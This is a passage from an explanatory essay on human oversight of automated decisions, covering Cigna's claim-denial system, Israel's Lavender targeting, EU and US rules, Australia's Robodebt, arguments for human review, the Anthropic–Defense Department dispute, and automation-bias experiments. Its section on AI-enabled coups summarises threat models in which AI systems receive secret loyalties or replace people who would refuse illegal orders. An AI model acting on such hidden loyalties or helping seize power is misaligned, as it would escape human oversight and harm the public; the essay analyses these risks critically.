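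Muney is right about the cost of reviewing every file. At five minutes each, the 300,000 files would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. But one doctor could have read a random sample of one file in a hundred in 250 hours, and that sample could have shown Cigna how often its list was wrong. The EDPS discusses sampling as a compromise for large volumes of decisions, but warns that it finds errors only after the decision and leaves those outside the sample uncorrected.

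Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the case has not reached trial. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six named plaintiffs had not gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had testified that every PxDx rejection comes with a separate letter, and there were none for these three. Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went ahead for at least some of the other three plaintiffs. These claims rest largely on a promise in the plaintiffs' insurance plans that a medical director would decide what was medically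 necessary.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that the case should cover all affected patients, and to set a deadline of 17 May 2027 for most motions. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

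### Twenty seconds per target

A graver dispute concerns how the Israeli army chose bombing targets in Gaza. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system named Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Officers then approved individual targets for bombing. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

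According to these officers, the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters. The army had earlier checked a sample by hand and found Lavender wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A check on sex would remove the women among them but leave every man whose name, phone or habits resembled a militant's. Twenty seconds is far longer than Cigna's doctors took, but the officers were not using the time to check whether the man was a militant.

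The army denies this account. It says it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one, and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the dispute is partly about what the rules required and partly about what officers did. An army can order its analysts to examine targets independently but press them so hard for new ones that nobody does the examination. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the system. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, what material they opened and how many names they rejected would do much to settle the question.

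The officers said that the army approved wide use of Lavender after the sample check. If they are right, whoever gave that approval knew roughly how often the system was wrong and had command responsibility. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, those commanders may have had meaningful control of the system even though the officers' review was nominal, in which case the blame for a wrongful strike would fall on the commanders for accepting the error rate.

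### Data protection law and the token reviewer

The most general legal rule on human review is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents or another law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make clearer when companies may rely on automated decisions.

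In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that organizations can't avoid the GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by adding a clerk who signs everything. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

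The EU Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan, and banks use this score when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision, but the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise each company could say the other was responsible, and the applicant would have no protection.

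These rulings apply to nominal review, but somebody has to prove that the review was nominal. The policyholder with the bad knee sees a letter with a doctor's name on it. The insurer has the records showing that the doctor approved it in four seconds. In Cigna's case, the public learned of the timings only because journalists obtained internal documents.

### Rules about who reviews

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much (automation bias), override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time for a review.

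None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules also leave gaps. The high-risk list includes software for hiring and firing and for public benefits. For private health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing, so software that refuses claims seems to fall outside it. The Act does not apply to military systems.

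The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must turn into national law by 2 December 2026, is stricter but covers only people who work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. A human must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can demand a written explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Those who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. That protection addresses the fear that kept some Polish advisers from changing their software's results.

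The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, and its rules vary by state and by field. Since January 2025, a California law has barred insurers from letting AI decide whether care is medically necessary and has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide. In September 2026, California added a law against firing workers on the decision of AI alone. The dismissal at Andon Market would probably be allowed under a rule that bars only decisions made by AI alone, since human staff reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out.

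An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required more than a reviewer's signature. If an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other relevant information, such as personnel files or a supervisor's evaluation. This would have ruled out approving a dismissal in a second or two.

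### Rules for weapons

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although people often say it does. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that the judgement can be about how, when and where to use a weapon rather than about each shot. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

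The directive would not bind Israel, and it would hardly apply to a system like Lavender even if the United States used one, because it governs weapons and such a system only lists names for an analyst. The law of war applies regardless of the technology, and it requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. It would be hard to argue that checking only whether the target is a man meets that standard when the analyst has other intelligence to consult.

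## Reasons to keep a human in the loop

There are at least five arguments for keeping a human in the loop, and the people needed depend on the argument. A missile officer, a benefits clerk and an insurer's doctor may each have to approve what software proposes, but for different reasons. Catching mistakes takes people with skill and time, while protection against a coup depends on how many people could refuse to take part.

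### People catch errors the system cannot see

The most common argument concerns accuracy:

1. Automated systems make some errors that they cannot detect from their own data.
2. A person who knows more about the situation can detect some of these errors.
3. A person who detects an error will stop it, if the decision has to wait for her approval.
4. Therefore, important decisions should wait for a person's approval.

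The most famous example of a person catching a machine's error is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system had misidentified as missile exhaust.

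To illustrate how much Petrov's point about the five missiles mattered, suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. About 99 alarms in 100 would then be false. Suppose also that only one attack in 100 would begin with about five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show about five. The odds that this alarm was false then rise to about 5,000 to 1. Petrov could reason this way because he knew something about American strategy that was not in the satellites' data.

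Petrov's success proves that a person can catch such an error, but it reveals little about how often people do. Someone who caught only one in 20 would still have had a 5% chance of catching this one. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, but would have missed a real attack. Petrov said he had been only about half sure. He also thought that his colleagues, who lacked his civilian training, might have reported an attack, in which case the outcome depended on which of several officers was on shift.

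Petrov did not control the missiles. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone.

People can also make an error that the system did not. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might.

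One can reply that a reviewer doesn't need to be right very often if the errors she catches are much worse than the ones she adds. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the chance that she catches a wrong one and *f* the chance that she overturns a right one. If a wrong decision that takes effect costs *L*, and a right decision that she blocks costs *B*, her review does more good than harm when

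*e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × B*

The insurer's doctor caught half of the 100 wrong refusals but overturned 6% of the 900 correct ones. The doctor passes this test if a wrongful refusal does at least 1.08 times as much harm as a wrongful payment, which seems likely when the refused claim is for a knee operation. For a nuclear launch, *L* is so large that even a poor reviewer could be worth having. But the same reasoning counts against review when delay is the worse mistake, as it may be for an emergency payment.

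### Rules need exceptions

Even a system that applies its rules perfectly can treat someone badly, if the rule doesn't suit her case. The argument from exceptions runs:

1. Every general rule gives the wrong result in some cases that its authors did not foresee.
2. Recognising such a case takes an understanding of both the case and the rule's purpose.
3. Software that applies the rule lacks this understanding.
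4. Therefore, a person who has it should be able to depart from the rule.

Aristotle made the first two points in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that laws are general, but some matters can't be settled correctly in general terms, so a judge should sometimes correct the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. In 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a modern example. A rule bans vehicles from a park, and veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule was presumably thinking of traffic.

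It was easier to argue that software lacks understanding when benefits offices used fixed formulas. A language model given the park rule and the veterans' request can point out that the rule probably wasn't meant for memorials. It might still miss facts that aren't in the file, such as a claimant's recent illness. A caseworker can call and ask, but an AI agent can also ask, as the insurer's agent did when it emailed the hospital for a missing scan report.

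A better reply is that an organisation should be slow to let software depart from its rules, because one flaw in the software's judgement would affect every case it handles, whereas a caseworker's bad judgement affects only her own cases. But human discretion can make the outcome depend on who decides the case, as the Miami asylum judges' widely differing decisions showed. The argument therefore supports giving someone discretion and requiring written reasons for each exception. Whether the decision-maker must be human depends on whether people or AI models use discretion better, which may change as the models improve.

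### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme provides evidence on both arguments. It began as a pilot in 2015, expanded in 2016 and ended in 2019. It was meant to find people who had earned more than they had reported to the benefits office. The tax office had a figure for each person's annual income, but the law based benefits on fortnightly income. The scheme's software estimated fortnightly income by dividing the annual figure by 26.

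Take a woman who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Her real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income the scheme assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefits she received | None | Full rate |

Her income for the year is A$26,000 either way, but the scheme treats her as having hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefits. Under the income test for the main unemployment benefit in 2016–17, the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would have reduced her payment by A$522.60, nearly all of it. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of about A$6,800, although she owed nothing. The error does not cancel out over the year, because she received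 no benefits in the fortnights when the scheme underestimated her income.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found in its July 2023 report that taking people out of the process was a key factor in the harm the scheme caused. Before the scheme, staff examined roughly 20,000 mismatches a year. They could ask employers for payslips, and averaged income only as a last resort. By late 2016 the software was opening about 20,000 cases a week. It sent each person a letter asking them to explain the mismatch online, and averaged their income if they did not reply or could not find their old payslips. The commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal", according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, and linked it to at least three suicides.

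This supports the argument from errors, since a clerk who looked at the woman's payslips would have seen the mistake in minutes. Robodebt is weaker evidence that rules need exceptions. People who move in and out of benefits often have irregular earnings, so averaging failed in ordinary cases, and a clerk could have treated the woman correctly by applying the law as written, without using discretion. Discretion would have helped more when someone did not answer the letter. A caseworker might have found out that the person had moved house or was in hospital, while the software went ahead without a reply.

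The commission's other findings count against the argument from errors, because people noticed the problem and the scheme carried on. In late 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law, but in 2015 officials told cabinet that the law did not need changing. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled repeatedly that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and few people heard of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. That same year Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department to explain what was going wrong. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded, in draft advice, that averaging was unlawful, and officials left the advice as a draft. The government gave up averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

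So the false premise is that a person who detects an error will stop it. Taylor saw the error but could not end the scheme, and the senior officials who could have ended it had reasons not to. None of these people had to approve individual debts, and a clerk who did would have had a chance to object to each one. But the scheme's targets for debt notices might well have led such a clerk to approve the woman's debt anyway.

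Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021, found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In that settlement, reached in 2020, the government agreed to repay more than A$720 million, drop demands for another A$400 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World. The victims appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A court approved this in June 2026, bringing the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that financed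 the lawsuit has since appealed over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

### Someone must answer for the decision

Many people who accept that a reviewer may not improve a decision still want one, so that somebody answers for it:

1. A decision that can seriously harm someone is acceptable only if a person can fairly be held responsible for it.
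2. Software cannot be held responsible.
3. If no person approves the decision, no person is responsible for it.
4. Therefore, a person should approve it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody could be blamed for what it did. Suppose such a weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not predict what it would do, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

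But people can be responsible for decisions they never approved. A delivery company pays for the damage when its driver hits a parked car, although no manager approved the turn. Likewise, whoever set the insurer's threshold at 0.7 can answer for the refusals it causes. Approval does not always make blame fair, either. If the doctor has four seconds for each letter and will lose her job for working more slowly, her signature makes her the moral crumple zone, and managers may escape blame because her name is on the letter.

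A defender of the argument can make the weaker claim that without an approver, responsibility tends to be spread across many people. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who caused any of them, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Software can make this worse by adding vendors and data scientists to the people involved. But people can cause the same confusion on their own, as they largely did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. In September 2024 the country's Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left.

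The accountability argument supports naming in advance a person who answers for the system and has the power to change or stop it. That person might be a senior manager who never sees an individual case. Having a junior employee approve each case would satisfy the argument's wording but would put the blame on someone with little control.

### Judgement by a person

The insurer's policyholder might have a complaint even if the software were right about her knee and a manager answered for it. She might feel that nobody had considered her. The argument behind this complaint does not depend on results:

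1. Whoever makes a serious decision about a person owes her respect, which includes considering her point of view.
2. Only another person can consider it in the way that respect requires.
3. Therefore, she is owed a decision by a person, whatever the accuracy of the software.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people in a democracy should be judged by those who could be judged in turn, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. In a criminal trial, a juror who convicts a defendant could one day stand trial herself, whereas software never could. She knows what it would be like to lose years of her life in prison, and she has to live under the standards she applies.

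In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one. Suppose that clerks wrongly refuse 6% of valid claims and software wrongly refuses 2%. Among 10,000 people with valid claims, insisting on clerks would deny another 400 what they were entitled to. Taking care to get a decision right is also a way of taking someone seriously, and it is hard to see how insisting on clerks respects those 400 people, especially if the clerks were tired or prejudiced.

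The case for human judgement may not rest only on accuracy. If a court convicted a guilty man using a perfect lie detector, without letting him speak, the verdict would be correct, but he could reasonably complain that he never had a chance to answer the charge. Software could give him that chance by taking his account and changing its conclusion in response, but it might not give him the knowledge that somebody had listened. Philosophers disagree about whether that matters apart from its effect on the verdict, and no experiment could settle the question.

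Even if respect is a reason to have a human decide, it is one of several considerations and can't justify every loss of accuracy. Few defendants would choose a judge who convicts one innocent person in three over software that convicts one in a thousand. Respect also matters more when someone faces prison than when she faces a parking fine. Letting people ask for a human decision, as EU data protection law already does in some cases, is one way to respect them without imposing a less accurate decision on everyone.

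Nominal oversight does not satisfy this argument. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim has not considered the patient's point of view. Robodebt's designers made it hard even to reach a person. The early letters left out the phone number of the team handling the cases because officials wanted people to respond online.

### Many people are harder to misuse than one machine

All these arguments assume that the organisation is trying to do something legitimate. The fifth does not:

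1. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power needs many other people to carry out orders.
2. Some of those people will refuse orders that are plainly illegal or cruel.
3. Software in their place would carry out the orders.
4. Therefore, people should stay in roles where their refusal can stop an abuse, above all in armies, police forces and government offices.

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. They had tanks in the streets, but the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

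In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this obstacle, and they identify three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might keep after an army or a ministry began using them. And a small group with exclusive access to the most advanced AI could use it to plan a coup or build weapons, without needing a large staff of strategists and engineers who might tell the press.

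History also gives reasons to doubt that people will refuse, or that refusing helps. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and his troops took part in the crackdown under other officers. As the refusal calculation showed, one person can stop a plan only if it cannot go ahead without her. But replacing people takes time, and a leader who has to replace many at once may fail.

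AI systems could also refuse illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and independent experts to check the models for secret loyalties. Such a model might be harder to bribe or frighten than a soldier. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas a general who wants his army to break the law has to win over or replace many people. The three therefore also want control over the most powerful systems to be shared, so that no single person can redirect them.

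Human approval of each decision does not by itself preserve people's power to refuse. If one loyal officer approves every target for a thousand armed drones, a human is in the loop for each attack, but the thousand people who might once have refused to fire are no longer involved. This power can also shrink without anyone plotting to seize control, through gradual disempowerment, as organisations replace staff with AI to save money.

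### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The most prominent dispute of 2026 over keeping people in control of AI weapons was between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute's history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the department's work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. The restrictions existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce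 them.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that today's AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that without proper oversight such weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops. He did not oppose the weapons in principle, accepting that they "may prove critical" to national defence and offering to help make them more reliable. His case is therefore mostly the argument from errors, and it would weaken as the technology improved.

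Amodei's objection to mass surveillance is closer to the argument about abuse of power. AI can automatically assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. This would once have taken a large staff. In a January essay that the court's order cites, he also called for firm limits on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

The department held that the government decides how to use its tools, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides therefore claimed to want similar limits on weapons, but disagreed about whether a company could insist on them in a contract.

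Even people who worry about coups have some reason to object to a supplier's veto. Anthropic's executives are also a small, unelected group, and they would gain a share of military power if they could approve or block individual operations. But the order found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its two restrictions, and a customer can look elsewhere if a company declines to supply a product for one purpose.

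It is also hard to tell what Parnell's assurance means in practice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, and the department's directive requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgement. In October, congressional auditors published a survey of officials working on ten of the department's AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Meanwhile, the department is expanding its use of such weapons, and Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, reports plans for a new military command devoted to them.

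On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to give way. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled in opposite ways under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

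The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. Lin held that the statute in her case applies only to a supplier with hostile intent, which Anthropic did not have. The appeals court's majority held that the other statute requires no such intent, so it was enough that Claude might fail when the military needed it. The dissenting judge thought both statutes required hostile intent. Neither ruling settled whether a person should have to approve each attack.

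Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

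The Department of Defense has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. In February, Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. A supplier that refuses alone has little effect if another will take its place, and the same is true of an applicant who turns down a job on RentAHuman.

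## Reasons against, and what experiments show

The simplest argument against human review is that a reviewer can add more mistakes than she removes. The earlier formula for weighing her review included the costs of wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. If the two cost the same, the costs cancel, and review reduces the number of mistakes only when

*e × c > (1 − e) × f*

As before, *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct decisions she overturns.

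Suppose the insurer's doctor catches 40% of the wrong refusals and overturns 3% of the correct ones. The table shows what her review does to 1,000 draft letters from an older version of the software and from a newer, more accurate one.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Errors she corrects | 40 | 20 |
| Errors she adds | 27 | 28.5 |
| Wrong after review | 87 (8.7%) | 58.5 (5.85%) |

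The software's break-even error rate is *f* / (*c* + *f*), or 0.03 / 0.43, which is about 7%. Below that rate, the doctor's review introduces more errors than it corrects. She is as good at her job as before, but the newer software leaves her fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil. An insurer that tested her only with the older version might keep her review long after it had become harmful.

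It could also drop her too early, because a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment are rarely equally bad. With the newer version, her review still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is at least 1.43 times as bad as a wrongful payment. If the software's error rate fell to 1%, a wrongful refusal would have to be about 7.4 times as bad for her review to remain worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that *c* and *f* stay fixed, which is unlikely. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A reviewer of very accurate software also rarely sees errors, so she would probably catch a smaller share of them. But people who expect few errors also tend to raise fewer false alarms, which would lower *f* and partly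 make up for the missed errors.

### How people and AI perform together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, mostly with AI systems that classified or predicted things rather than generating text. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large difference, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

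When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

In one experiment, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People working alone got 55% of the reviews right, and with the AI's help they got 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. With the birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors, or 63%. The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so it can't explain why adding people improved accuracy in one and reduced it in the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the AI.

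Combinations also did worse when people chose among fixed options (−0.27) than when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The second figure rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. An insurer's refusal letter involves both kinds of task, choosing whether to pay and writing the letter.

The same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this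 doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. The agents may also have missed or misread studies. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an AI agent from a different model family check more.

In most of the experiments in the first analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova directly tested what happens when people are allowed to adjust an automated decision. They published the experiment in a journal in 2024 and summarise it in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers told them, truthfully, that the two were equally accurate.

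When the students had to accept the estimate as it stood, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates that were far off than those that were nearly right, and when they did adjust the far-off ones, they tended to change them by less. So the students were not a good safeguard against the model's worst errors.

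The students had little chance of doing better because they had only a short profile and no outside knowledge like Stanislav Petrov's. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about reviewers with no extra information than about a caseworker who can call the claimant.

### Automation bias

People can also overturn too few of a machine's recommendations. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other work, and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

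*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were far less accurate when given wrong suggestions than when given right ones. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. There was no real AI product, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from AI, not how well they work with an actual tool.

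In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis diagnosed six written cases. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, than those who received sound advice.

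In one trial, doctors who saw ChatGPT advice with errors planted in some cases put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for doctors who saw unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors with flawed advice still got about 62% of the altered ones right, so they rejected the planted error more often than not. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

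Doctors have also trusted a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. Doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that later work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or the model is built into the way they work.

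Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The participants thought an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them, copying mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Participants caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Most participants (79%) also rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

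Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the other participants did, perhaps to avoid the extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no real difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. People who were wary of AI did better than those who liked it, so the choice of reviewers may matter more than small changes to their pay.

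Experiments like these may exaggerate the problem, because many participants have no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their jobs. The mammography experiment is an exception, because its radiologists were doing a familiar task.

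Evidence from real clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, compared the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's report on a patient with those of doctors who did not. The researchers could not tell the two sets apart, and took this as evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the reports, or if the reports mostly matched what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

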